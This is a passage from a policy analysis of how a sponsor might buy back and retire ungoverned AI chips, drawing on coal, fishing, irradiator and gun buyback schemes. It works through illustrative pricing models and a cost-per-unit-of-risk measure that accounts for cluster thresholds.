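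Over seven rounds of tenders, Germany accepted bids from 41 facilities for about 10.7 of the 10.9 gigawatts of coal capacity it had sought, and banned coal at three more. The tenders had cost about €700 million by February 2023, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The last round can have added at most about €24 million.

Neither pressure was enough when electricity became very expensive in 2022. If the operator in the example could make €100,000 per megawatt in a year, it would lose money by closing to avoid a €30,000 cut. *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, blames high power prices for the shortage of bids and adds that the maximum was too low for such a market. The government also let some plants that were due to close return to the market temporarily. The rental price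 of chips can rise quickly too, and a government that had stored surrendered chips might be tempted to release them during a shortage.

#### Would the plants have closed anyway?

Some coal plants would probably have closed without payment. One bidder in the third round asked for nothing, so it either planned to stop regardless or gained something else by winning. A first-round winner asked for only €6,047 per megawatt. The regulator noted in 2021 that operators were closing or converting plants outside the scheme. Plants with poor prospects had the most to gain from bidding, and the lack of bids when power prices rose is consistent with this.

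These clues aren't enough to estimate what share of the closures were additional. Under this system, a plant that is about to close gets little if it bids low, so low bids are less of a problem than they seem. But the operator can bid higher, and in a round with few bidders, a plant that would have closed the next month can collect the maximum.

Age is a poor guide to which plants would have closed. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* lists Moorburg in Hamburg among the winners of the first round, although the plant had opened only in 2015. Frontier Economics' *Modern coal plants are top of the list to be shut down* objects that new and refurbished plants would close first while older, dirtier ones kept running. The ranking rule partly explains this, since modern plants tend to run for more hours and so emit more per megawatt of capacity.

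Paying the busiest plants to close avoids the car schemes' problem of collecting machines that are nearly worn out, but people still need the electricity. If the old plant in the example runs longer to replace the modern one's output, each megawatt-hour that moves between them adds 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A sponsor that paid most for heavily used chips could see something similar. The university might surrender servers that researchers use every day and then switch on the eight in its storeroom.

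### Fishing boats and the expectation of payment

Governments have also bought fishing boats or licences where there were too many boats for the available fish, but the fishing power removed this way can return. An owner with two boats may sell the older one and spend the money on a stronger engine for the other. Licence holders who had stopped fishing may start again once there is less competition. If a government buys 20 of 100 boats and each of the other 80 can then catch 25% more, the fleet can catch as much as before.

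In 2005 the economists Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila argued, much as Mullin did about guns, that fishing fleet owners who expect a buyback will invest more in boats beforehand. A fishing boat is often worth little outside its fishery, so an investor would normally worry about being stuck with it when catches decline. Expecting a buyback removes some of that worry, and so can help create the excess fleet that the government later pays to reduce.

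Suppose a fishing boat costs $1 million, will earn $900,000 over its life, and can't be resold. A sensible firm won't build it. But if the firm is sure that the government will eventually buy the boat for $200,000, it expects to make $100,000 and builds it. The government then pays to scrap a boat that would not have existed without its promise, and that has caught fish in the meantime.

This argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how confident firms are that they will be paid. A single surprise buyback affects earlier investment much less than a series of buybacks does. Unlike most gun owners, firms can also lobby for the scheme they expect, and they buy in bulk. The $3,000 saving per chip in the earlier example comes to $30 million on an order for 10,000 chips, which is large enough for finance departments to take into account.

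Fishing schemes show why a chip sponsor would want both an early cut-off date and a rule like the FCC's against new purchases.

### What this means for different chip owners

The four kinds of scheme went wrong in different ways.

| Scheme | Participation | Delay | Overpayment | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom equipment | Money ran out before applicants did | 42% of priority projects complete five weeks after the deadline | May cover upgrades that were due anyway | Recipients promise not to buy more |
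| Caesium irradiators | 94% of blood irradiators gone or under contract | Months to years of planning for each removal | Some owners would have switched anyway | US regulator still licenses new caesium machines |
| German coal plants | Nearly all the capacity sought | Up to 30 months before a ban takes effect | High bids win when bidders are few | Remaining plants can run for longer |
| Fishing boats | Depends on price and prospects | Depends on the scheme | Can pay for boats built in expectation of it | Better engines and revived licences |

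An owner's willingness to take part seems to depend more on what it gives up than on whether it is a firm or a household. Hospitals were glad to give up irradiators that were a liability, while German coal plant operators stayed away once their plants became profitable in 2022. A chip in heavy use is more like a profitable coal plant than an unwanted irradiator.

#### Cloud companies

A large cloud company can work out what each chip will earn, so a reverse auction suits it better than a posted price. But the auction depends on competition. If a sponsor wants to retire 50,000 H100-equivalents and all the smaller bidders together offer 30,000, a cloud company that knows this will bid the maximum, because the sponsor can't reach its target without it. The sponsor could settle for retiring less capacity or threaten a ban without compensation, as Germany did, but the threat would be credible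 only once governed replacements were available in quantity.

Cloud companies can also move work between sites within hours. If one surrenders 5,000 old chips in Virginia and runs its other ungoverned chips harder, its total work on ungoverned chips may fall less than the sponsor expects. A promise covering the company's whole fleet, like the one the FCC requires of carriers, would prevent it from buying more ungoverned chips but not from using the ones it kept.

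#### Universities

A university resembles the research laboratories that were slow to give up their caesium irradiators. It cares about continuity and has little spare money, and the people who use the equipment usually don't sign the contract. Representatives of the University of California, which set out to replace more than 90% of its irradiators, told the National Academies that it was important to involve senior managers and researchers, and to allow exceptions for work that X-rays could not do.

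For the university with 512 H100s, a useful offer might include a few months in which the old and new chips both run, and some staff time for moving programs across. This would add to the cost, but it might persuade laboratories that would refuse a somewhat higher price alone. Paying after the old servers have gone, as the NNSA does, protects the sponsor. But the university then has to pay full price for the new chips first, so a poorer institution might need a loan or an advance.

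#### Small data centres

Small data centres have most in common with the rural carriers. Many could not afford to replace their equipment without help, and they cannot switch it off while customers depend on it. They would also be among the last to get new chips. A scheme that covered only two-fifths of the cost would probably leave them waiting for the rest.

Small owners would also struggle with paperwork. Carriers had filed 57,743 claims by the end of May 2026, or roughly 450 for each priority project. Neenan reports that Summit Ridge Group, a consultancy that works with several carriers, told the FCC that four months was too short to complete the closing documents and that the programme should pay for outside help. A firm with 50 chips might decide that selling them to a broker was less trouble. Small owners would find a fixed payment for each chip easier to claim than a reimbursement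 of costs, even if it paid some of them more than they needed.

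## What owners would ask for their chips, and who would accept

The price a sponsor would have to pay depends on who owns the chips and what else the owner could do with them. An owner with H100s in a storeroom would ask a very different price from one renting identical chips to an AI company.

### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs.

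The 15.7 million traced chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use seem to belong to just seven companies. The count is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The five companies' 71% share of the 20.2 million total is 14.3 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives about 852,000 for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, and 550,000 for the AI developer xAI. Adding these to the 14.3 million makes 15.7 million.

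| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, bought legally | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 million (range 0.29–1.6 million) | 3% |
| Everyone else | 2.7 million | 13% |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes all their errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated this remainder by about 1 million H100-equivalents because it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). The totals count chips sold before 2026, including some that have since failed.

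Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia capacity in the last row. But CoreWeave cites an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, which would leave those 15 with less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents. The other 1.8 million or more would have to be spread among Asian clouds, very small ones, ordinary companies (Tesla had 120,000) and universities. Nobody seems to have published a separate count for universities, which would probably be the easiest owners to approach about a buyback.

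The table lists chips by owner rather than by user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes to the cloud companies that supply it. A sponsor worried about what a developer is training on rented chips would therefore have to make its offer to the cloud company that owns them.

### What old chips rent and sell for

The H100 has been on the market for about four years, and its rental price rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On the trading platform Ornn, the hourly price climbed 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

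H100 rental prices differ considerably between measures, however. In mid-October, customers were paying neoclouds $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). CoreWeave lists the H100 at about $6.16 an hour and the older A100 at $2.70 (Centrum.cz, *Chcete pořádně vydělat*, 2026).

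Two reports that rely on Ornn's figures disagree about how much H100 rents rose between January and October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. One of them may have confused the rise since January with the gap between actual rents and a standard depreciation schedule. According to the Russian report, H100 rents fell to 23% below their January level before they recovered, so an offer that looked generous in March could have looked poor by September.

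Resale prices are harder to pin down because most sales are private. The data firm Silicon Data found in September that the H100 had lost less than half its original price and that the A100, a 2020 model, still sold for a quarter of its original price, according to *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026). If an H100 cost about $31,000 new, it would resell for at least $16,000. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of a trading platform, lists an H100 at $25,860 and an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory at $9,490, but labels its prices as illustrative. In October a dealer offered 9,600 of the 40-gigabyte A100s on eBay, which Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* valued at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each. A sponsor that offered one price for every A100 would overpay for the less valuable ones and get none of the more valuable ones.

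Companies commonly spread the cost of a chip over six years in their accounts. On that schedule, an H100 bought for $31,000 in 2023 has a book value of about $15,500 today, and a company that surrendered it for less would have to report a loss. On a four-year schedule, its book value would be under $8,000. Neither figure is a good guide to the chip's value in use. Silicon Data considers both the H100 and the A100 worth well above what three- to five-year schedules would imply, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*, and the V100, launched nearly ten years ago, can still run some medium-sized language models. There seem to be no good public figures on how often chips of this age fail.

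### How shortages keep old chips running

Old chips hold their value mainly because new ones are hard to get. SemiAnalysis reports that the rush for computing capacity has also pushed up the prices of memory, fibre-optic cable and data-centre space. A company that has to wait months for a new server rents an old one in the meantime, which gives its owner less reason to scrap it.

CoreWeave has extended some A100 contracts to 2029, when the design will be nine years old. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but will retire nothing in 2026.

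Small owners would also struggle to replace their chips with newer ones, because Nvidia increasingly sells its newest chips as complete systems costing millions of dollars. One of its current racks holds 72 chips and costs up to $6.5 million, or about $90,000 a chip. A laboratory that surrenders eight H100s can't easily buy just two or three of these chips. Renting isn't simple either. Startups told TecnoAndroid that rental suppliers who used to ask for a one-year commitment now often want three years, with 30–40% paid in advance.

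If a shortage would otherwise lead owners to keep their old chips running for years, more of the retirements a sponsor pays for would happen only because of the payment. In a glut, the sponsor could pay less for each chip, but owners would have scrapped or stored more of them anyway.

The shortage may already be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, which summarises that report, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, and sellers made up 59% of those at a trading event for computing contracts, and buyers 23%. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some AI developers are reselling rented capacity they don't need. However, SemiAnalysis saw prices recover slightly at the end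 of the month, and the rents that fell were for chips newer than the H100.

### Working out a reservation price

The offer an owner will accept depends on the use they still expect to get from the chip, as in the model of car owners. This is fairly simple to calculate for a chip that earns rent. All the inputs in this first version are illustrative.

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and has a paying customer 70% of the time. It brings in an average of $1.40 an hour. Electricity, space and staff cost $0.50 an hour, whether or not anyone is using the chip. That leaves $0.90 an hour, or $7,884 a year.

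The owner would get this income over several years, and money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 15%, a dollar due in one year is worth 87 cents now, in two years 76 cents and in three years 66 cents. Three yearly payments of $7,884 are therefore worth about $18,000 today. In general, if *r* is the hourly rent, *u* the share of hours rented, *c* the hourly running cost, *d* the discount rate and *T* the number of years left, the earning value is

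*V* = 8,760 × (*ru* − *c*) × [1/(1 + *d*) + 1/(1 + *d*)² + … + 1/(1 + *d*)^*T*]

The next table keeps the running cost, discount rate and three-year life the same and changes the rent and use.

| Case | Hourly rent | Share of hours rented | Yearly income after costs | Earning value over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $2.00 | 70% | $7,884 | $18,000 |
| One-year contracts, October 2025 | $1.70 | 70% | $6,044 | $13,800 |
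| Prices paid, October 2026 | $2.74 | 70% | $12,422 | $28,400 |
| Prices paid, October 2026, busier owner | $2.74 | 80% | $14,822 | $33,800 |
| Advertised prices, October 2026 | $3.53 | 70% | $17,266 | $39,400 |
| Prices paid in October 2026, less 35% | $1.78 | 70% | $6,541 | $14,900 |

A chip's value changes by a larger percentage than its rent because the running cost stays the same. A 37% rise in rent, from $2 to $2.74, raises the value by 58%. If H100 rents now fell as far as rents for some newer chips reportedly have, the value would drop by nearly half. A sponsor that announced a fixed price a year in advance could easily find it far too high or too low.

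The table includes an 80% row because Epoch AI assumed 80% utilization and an H100 rent of $2 when checking its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet. Those assumptions gave revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion.

Constant rent for three years is a generous assumption. If the rent starts at $2.74 and falls by 20% a year, the value is about $21,800 instead of $28,400. If the rent holds steady but a tenth of the chips fail at the start of each year, the value is about $23,300. But the calculation excludes resale value, and selling the chip for $5,000 after three years would add about $3,300.

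CoreWeave's list price for an A100 is about 44% of its H100 price. If that ratio holds in the wider market, an A100 rents for about $1.20 and has an earning value of $6,800. That value falls between the resale prices of the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions, which suggests that the method is not far off.

### The value of staying ungoverned

An owner may also care about keeping a chip that nobody else can monitor or restrict. Call the amount that would compensate for losing this *U*. If *P* is the cash payment and *D* the value of any trade-in discount, the owner accepts when

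*P* + *D* > *V* + *U*

An owner who could sell the chip for more than it would earn uses the resale price instead of *V*. An owner who was going to sell anyway can leave out *U*, since the chip would be gone in either case.

For a university with nothing to hide, *U* is probably small. In the earlier example of paying for location software, the university wanted $500 a year per chip, which over three years is worth about $1,100 today. If an H100 has an earning value of $28,400, the university would ask for about $29,500. An offer of $10,000 in cash plus a $20,000 discount on a governed chip would be just enough.

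That assumes the university would have bought the new chip anyway, so the discount is worth its full $20,000. Suppose instead that the new chip costs $90,000 and the university thinks it is worth only $80,000. The discount lowers the price to $70,000, which leaves the university $10,000 better off. The offer is then worth $20,000 in total, and the university refuses. A discount is worth less than its stated amount to owners who had no plans to upgrade.

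### A university with idle chips

Some of the university's 512 H100s are worth much more to it than others. The 64 in the storeroom earn nothing and don't spare anyone the expense of renting other chips, so only their resale price matters. If a broker would pay $16,000 each, the university should refuse any lower offer. But if nobody has time to find a broker, wipe the disks and get the sale approved, the practical alternative is to leave the chips where they are, and a few thousand dollars and free collection might be enough.

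Each of the 128 chips that the university plans to replace in the spring is worth the rental cost it saves until then plus its resale price. At October prices, renting the same capacity would cost about $1,035 a month more per chip than running the university's own. Four months of that saving plus a resale price of $16,000 comes to about $20,000 per chip. If the new servers arrive a year late, each old chip will save another $12,400, and the university will want to keep it even if its resale price drops by a few thousand dollars.

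The other 320 chips run research jobs every day. If the university gave them up, it would have to buy computing to replace them, and as a small customer it may have to pay the advertised price of $3.53. At that price, a chip in use 70% of the time is worth $39,400 to the university. The same chip would be worth less to many cloud companies, which would lose the rent they would have received for it.

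If these chips ran only 30% of the time, however, each would be worth about $11,200, and the university would do better to sell them and rent the hours it needed. It might not see it that way, because many laboratories don't pay for their own electricity. A chip they already have seems almost free, while rented computing comes out of a research grant.

The moderate offer in the earlier example, which attracted only the first two groups, would therefore have to be about $20,000 per chip. A price of $40,000 might attract nearly all 512 chips, although some research groups would still refuse because they could not bear the interruption.

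### A cloud company with tenants

A cloud company whose H100s are busy 80% of the time would ask for about $33,800 each at October prices. It may also have promised the chips to customers for years, as CoreWeave has with its A100s, and would have to compensate them or supply something equivalent. Some companies have borrowed against their data centres, so a lender may also need to agree. *U* probably matters less here, because large cloud companies are easy for regulators to find and already keep billing records of what customers use.

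Limited electricity gives a cloud company a reason to prefer a trade-in. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its supporting equipment need about 1,470 watts, and a newer B300 about 2,260. A company with no spare power could therefore replace 100 H100s with 65 B300s. At recent rents, with every chip rented, the H100s would bring in $274 an hour and the B300s $467. The company would need a supplier able to deliver the new chips and nearly $6 million to buy them. If it has both, it may be glad to give up the old chips for much less than $33,800 each. Many such companies would have upgraded anyway, so the sponsor would mainly be paying to keep the old chips off the resale market.

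A moderate cash offer would therefore probably bring in little of the capacity held by the seven largest known owners, which is more than three-quarters of the total. A price high enough for one of them could bring in far more chips than the sponsor had budgeted for.

### Data centres that have lost their customers

Some smaller clouds in Asia may now be much more willing to sell. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for certain overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese customers. Operators who had bought chips to serve those customers began looking for other buyers, and the deals under discussion involve thousands of B300s, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier (The Business Times' *Asia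 data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*).

A 7% fall in rent matters much less to these operators than an empty data centre. Suppose a B300 costs $0.80 an hour to run. At a rent of $7.19 an hour and 70% use, its earning value over three years is about $85,000. If the operator loses half its customers and use drops to 35%, that value falls to $34,000.

A buyback sponsor should try to reach owners like this one, which has expensive chips, few customers, and contacts in the market that the controls are meant to close. Whether its B300s would qualify depends on how the sponsor classifies Blackwell chips with attestation. The sponsor would also have to compete with smugglers, who could resell the chips in China for several times what they cost elsewhere.

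### An owner evading controls

According to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), the black-market price of a "rack" of B300s in China reached $2.8 million in November. The "rack" is probably an eight-chip server, because a full rack of 72 chips costs more than twice as much legally. If so, each smuggled chip costs $350,000, nearly four times the legal price of $90,000.

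The premium seems to have been much smaller in 2025. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* described racks of B200s on offer for $489,000 each. If each rack also held eight chips, the price was about $61,000 per chip. Chips of that generation typically cost less than $50,000 each in a large legal order.

The premium is lower for older chips. Chinese black-market prices for A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). The dealer on eBay was asking about $50,000 per eight-chip A100 server, so if the servers were comparable, the premium was at most $32,000 a server, or $4,000 a chip.

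H100 rents in China show no obvious premium. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports an eight-chip H100 server in north-western China offered at 87,000 yuan a month. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $2.15 per chip-hour, less than the $2.74 that customers elsewhere were paying. This is only one listing, and the terms may differ, but buyers in China appear to pay most for chips they can't easily get any other way.

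These prices put rough limits on what an evading owner would give up by surrendering a chip. Someone with a smuggled B300 could sell it for around $350,000, minus a dealer's cut, and would have no reason to accept less from a sponsor. The owner shouldn't ask for much more either, because around $350,000 would buy a replacement on the black market. An owner who accepted the legal price would forgo about $260,000 for a B300, up to $4,000 for an A100, and perhaps very little for an H100.

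Most of this premium probably reflects the difficulty of getting chips into China, so it works better as an upper bound on *U* than as an estimate. A Chinese company that trains ordinary chatbots might accept a governed chip if it could buy one legally. The bound would not hold for an owner running a secret project who could not replace the chips quickly or feared that any purchase would attract attention. That owner might refuse any price, and would have no use for credit towards a chip that reports its location.

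Stricter enforcement makes these owners more expensive to buy out, because it raises the value of every chip already smuggled. The A100 prices that James reports rose for that reason. Stricter enforcement should also make new smuggling harder, so a sponsor would not want it relaxed, but the sponsor can't expect many smugglers to accept a price set for universities.

A buyback that paid the black-market price would have to exclude chips bought after a cut-off date. Otherwise, anyone able to buy a B300 legally for $90,000 could hand it in for $350,000. But owners would have to prove when they bought their chips, and an owner of smuggled chips may have no proof that it could safely show.

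## The cost per unit of risk removed, and how the terms of the offer change it

A sponsor can easily count the chips it has bought, but the count doesn't correct for adverse selection, refill or retirements that would have happened anyway. Nobody seems to have published a measure for AI chips that corrects for all three. A simple one combines the corrections that evaluators of car and refrigerator schemes made, and adds a term for danger:

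cost per unit of risk removed = *C* ÷ [*N* × *a* × *y* × (1 − *f*) × *w*]

Here *C* is the total cost, including administration, and *N* is the capacity surrendered, in H100-equivalents. The share of this capacity that is additional is *a*, and each additional retirement prevents an average of *y* years of further use. The share that owners replace is *f*. The risk weight, *w*, compares the danger of the surrendered chips with that of the average ungoverned chip, which has a weight of 1. One unit of risk removed is therefore one H100-equivalent of average danger kept out of use for a year.

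Suppose a sponsor spends $1 billion to retire 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 40% of the retirements are additional. If each of those 40,000 would have run for another three years, the program removes 120,000 H100-equivalent-years, which a refill of 25% reduces to 90,000. With a risk weight of 1, each unit costs about $11,100. If the retired chips are only a tenth as dangerous as average, the 90,000 count as 9,000 and each unit costs about $111,000. At that rate, removing as much risk as idling one average chip for a year costs more than three times the price of a new H100.

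To avoid counting the same loss twice, the evaluator has to treat a chip with four months left as either not additional, or additional with a third of a year avoided. Administrative costs are also easy to leave out. If the $1 billion covers only payments to owners, and running the scheme adds 19% as it did in Australia, the $11,100 becomes $13,200.

### Where a risk weight could come from

No one has measured risk weights for chips, but Australian gun figures give an idea of their size. In the two years after the reforms, 9% of gun homicides involved a licensed owner with a registered gun. Suppose such guns made up 80% of all guns, which is a guess. Their risk weight is then 0.09 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.11, and the weight of all other guns is 0.91 ÷ 0.2, or 4.55. Removing one gun from the second group would reduce risk as much as removing about 40 from the first.

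A weight of 0.1 for a university's chips is therefore plausible if the university would keep them until they failed. But if one in ten would otherwise end up, through resale, with an owner whose chips have a weight of 4.5, the average weight rises from 0.12 to about 0.56, and the cost per unit falls by almost four-fifths. So finding out where universities' old servers go might be the sponsor's most useful research.

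### How much each input matters

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the $11,100 example. Several of the ranges come from studies of purchases rather than retirements, so they are rough guides at best.

| Input | Range | Basis for the range | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per H100-equivalent | $10,000 to $40,000 | Estimated asking prices, October 2026 | $11,100 to $44,400 |
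| Share additional | 88% to 10% | Car buyers' own answers; American appliance rebates | $5,100 to $44,400 |
| Years avoided | 5 years to 8 months | Assumption for Mexican refrigerators; car vouchers | $6,700 to $50,000 |
| Share refilled | 0% to 75% | A promise not to buy more, fully kept; a guess | $8,300 to $33,300 |
| Risk weight | 4.5 to 0.1 | Australian gun homicides | $2,500 to $111,100 |

The inputs are multiplied together, so the most favourable values give about $500 a unit and the least favourable about $24 million. Neither extreme is likely, since the inputs tend to move together. A price of $40,000 would bring in busy chips with years of use left, while $10,000 would bring in mostly chips that no one had got round to selling. H100s were reselling for at least $16,000 in the autumn of 2026, so the number of chips bought in the $1 billion example is probably too high for the price.

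The refill range has the weakest basis, because most of the guns Australians bought after the buyback were of permitted types. For chips, the figure would depend heavily on whether manufacturers still sold ungoverned models.

### Why risk does not add up chip by chip

The formula counts the danger from each chip separately. That is roughly right for running models, because a server with eight chips can run a copy of a model, and a hundred such servers can run a hundred copies, wherever they are. In training, however, the chips work on a single model and have to keep exchanging results.

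Suppose two sites train a model together and must exchange 20 gigabytes after every 10 seconds of calculation. A link that carries 25 gigabits a second needs 6.4 seconds for the exchange, so the chips are calculating 61% of the time. An office connection of 1 gigabit a second needs 160 seconds, which reduces that to 6%. Developers can reduce the lost time by exchanging results less often, so scattering the chips hinders an evader but does not rule out training.

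The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if someone has networked them to work together. A cluster needs monitoring if either its speed or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, so three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would need monitoring.

The memory limit, which is meant to prevent illicit training across several sites, also matters for pricing. An A100 with 80 gigabytes has as much memory as an H100 but is about a third as fast. Seventeen of them exceed the limit but count as only about five H100-equivalents by speed. A sponsor paying $10,000 per H100-equivalent by speed alone would offer about $3,200 for each A100, far less than other buyers seem to pay for the 80-gigabyte version.

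The larger problem is that a cluster can lose many chips and still reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the university's 512 H100s would reach it in 23 days. A sponsor that buys all 512 removes that possibility. If it instead buys eight chips from each of 64 universities with clusters of that size, the formula gives the same cost per unit, but all 64 clusters remain, and each would need only about nine more hours to reach the banned level.

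If inspectors would discover a forbidden run after 60 days, a cluster needs about 195 H100s to finish in time. Buying 300 of the university's chips leaves 212, which can finish in 55 days. Buying another 18 leaves 194, which can't finish in 60. Buying those 18 chips therefore reduces this particular danger more than buying the first 300. Koopmanschap and Barten make the general point that chips outside monitoring can break an agreement once their combined computing power passes the agreement's threshold.

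A sponsor worried about training should therefore count both H100-equivalent-years and the clusters it has reduced below a dangerous size. At $10,000 a chip, reducing the university's cluster to fewer than 195 chips would cost $3.18 million. Buying loose chips still deserves some credit because somebody could collect them into a new cluster. For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose that governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

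### Proof that the chips work

Refusing dead chips lowers the cost without reducing the risk removed, provided nobody could repair them. If 30,000 of the 100,000 chips in the worked example are beyond repair, refusing them saves $300 million, and the cost per unit of risk removed falls from $11,100 to $7,800.

Requiring proof of recent use is a stricter test, but it could backfire because it would exclude the 64 working chips in the university's storeroom, which may be cheap to buy and which a broker could resell to anyone. The sponsor would probably do better to test every chip on arrival and use job records only to help set the price. A record of heavy use suggests that a chip has more years of use ahead of it in the same place, but is little help in predicting where the chip would go next.

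### Paying more for a whole cluster

A flat price of $20,000 a chip would bring in only the 192 chips that the university has in storage or will soon replace, for $3.84 million. The remaining 320 could still perform 10²⁴ operations in 37 days. To buy those too, the sponsor would have to pay about $40,000 for each of the 512 chips, or $20.5 million in total.

An all-or-nothing offer saves the sponsor $3.6 million and leaves no cluster behind. The university values its chips at $16,000 for an idle one to $39,400 for a busy one, which adds up to $16.2 million. It should therefore accept $33,000 a chip for the whole cluster, or $16.9 million, because its gain on the idle chips makes up for its loss on the busy ones.

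Owners could exploit the higher price by assembling clusters just to sell them. A dealer might collect loose chips from 60 laboratories, connect them and claim the bonus. The sponsor can prevent most of this by paying the bonus only for chips that were working together on some past date. It also needs a rule for owners who split their holdings. The draft treaty forbids breaking up a cluster, or moving chips between sites, to get around monitoring, and a buyback contract could contain the same terms.

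### Auctions that rank bids by risk

A reverse auction that accepted the lowest bids per chip would favour the chips whose removal reduces risk least. A sponsor could instead rank bids by cost per unit of risk removed, as Germany ranked coal plants by price per tonne of carbon dioxide. This illustration ranks bids that way and assumes that every bidder keeps a promise not to replace the chips it retires.

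| Bidder | Bid per H100-equivalent | Share additional | Years avoided | Risk weight | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with idle chips | $6,000 | 30% | 1 | 0.2 | $100,000 |
| Cloud company about to sell to a broker | $18,000 | 80% | 3 | 1 | $7,500 |
| University with busy chips | $40,000 | 90% | 4 | 0.2 | $55,600 |

The cloud company's bid is three times the laboratory's, but it would remove by far the most risk for the money. Germany could use measured emissions, but a risk weight is a judgement, which owners might challenge in court. If the sponsor published its method, some owners would try to look more dangerous than they were. For example, a firm could get a quote from a dubious broker to show where its chips might end up. Broad categories based on records from before the announcement would be cruder than individual weights but harder to manipulate.

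### A price that falls over time

A falling price, like the maximum in Germany's tenders, adds to the years avoided only if it drops by more each month than the chip earns. At October 2026 rents, an H100 in use 70% of the time made about $1,035 a month after running costs. If the offer falls by $500 a month, the owner of that chip gains by waiting, while an owner with idle chips loses money and so accepts the offer at once.

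A gentle fall in the offer price mostly speeds up the surrender of idle chips. A fall of $1,500 a month would also put pressure on owners whose chips are in use, but it would reduce a $30,000 offer to $12,000 within a year, by which time many would prefer to go to a broker. The steeper fall also favours owners who had already ordered replacements, since they can act first, which lowers the additional share. A sponsor could reduce this problem by letting owners lock in today's price with a binding contract and deliver the chips when their replacements arrive.

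### A cut-off date for purchases

If a cut-off date lowers the refill share from 25% to 10%, the cost in the worked example falls from $11,100 to $9,300 a unit. But the date also excludes owners who lack papers for their chips, including those with smuggled chips. If excluding them lowers the average risk weight from 1 to 0.8, the cost rises to $11,600, slightly more than the $11,100 it would be without a cut-off date.

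A purchase-date cut-off is most justified while manufacturers still sell ungoverned chips, because dealers can replace every chip they hand in with a new one from the factory. Once production has stopped, dealers who search storerooms for old chips help the sponsor find them. The sponsor could then base the cut-off on the date of manufacture instead, which it can check from the serial number without asking how the owner got the chip.

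### A ban that comes later

An announced ban lowers the price owners will accept, but it also reduces what the payment achieves. Suppose a busy H100 has three years left and a ban will take effect in two. A law-abiding owner would stop using the chip then anyway, so buying it today avoids two years of use instead of three. The chip's earning value falls by 29%, from $28,400 to $20,200, while the years avoided fall by 33%, so each year of this owner's use costs slightly more to avoid than it would without the ban.

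The ban removes the third year of use at no cost to the sponsor, though it does cost the owner. The sponsor should therefore judge the ban and the payment as one policy, and not credit the payment with retirements that the ban would have caused. Payment can also discourage owners from selling their chips, in the two years before the ban, to buyers abroad or to people who don't intend to comply. If the ban would lead to such sales for 30% of chips, preventing them could be worth more than preventing the two years of lawful use.

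### An offer that combines these terms

A hypothetical offer could combine these terms. The sponsor invites sealed bids for whole clusters of working chips that owners already held on a past date. It ranks the bids by cost per unit of risk, using a few broad categories of owner, and sets a maximum that falls every three months. Winners promise not to acquire more ungoverned chips. They get most of the money on delivery and the rest once the sponsor certifies destruction. A ban follows once governed replacements are on sale in quantity.

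Such an offer would buy fewer chips. Suppose $1 billion buys 40,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each. If 70% are additional, with three years avoided, 10% refilled and a risk weight of 0.5, the offer removes 37,800 units of risk at about $26,500 each. The plain offer of $10,000 for anyone's chips, with a risk weight of 0.1, buys 100,000 chips but removes only 9,000 units, at about $111,000 each. These inputs are guesses, but a sponsor that reported only the number of chips bought would make the worse scheme look two and a half times as good.

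### Certified destruction

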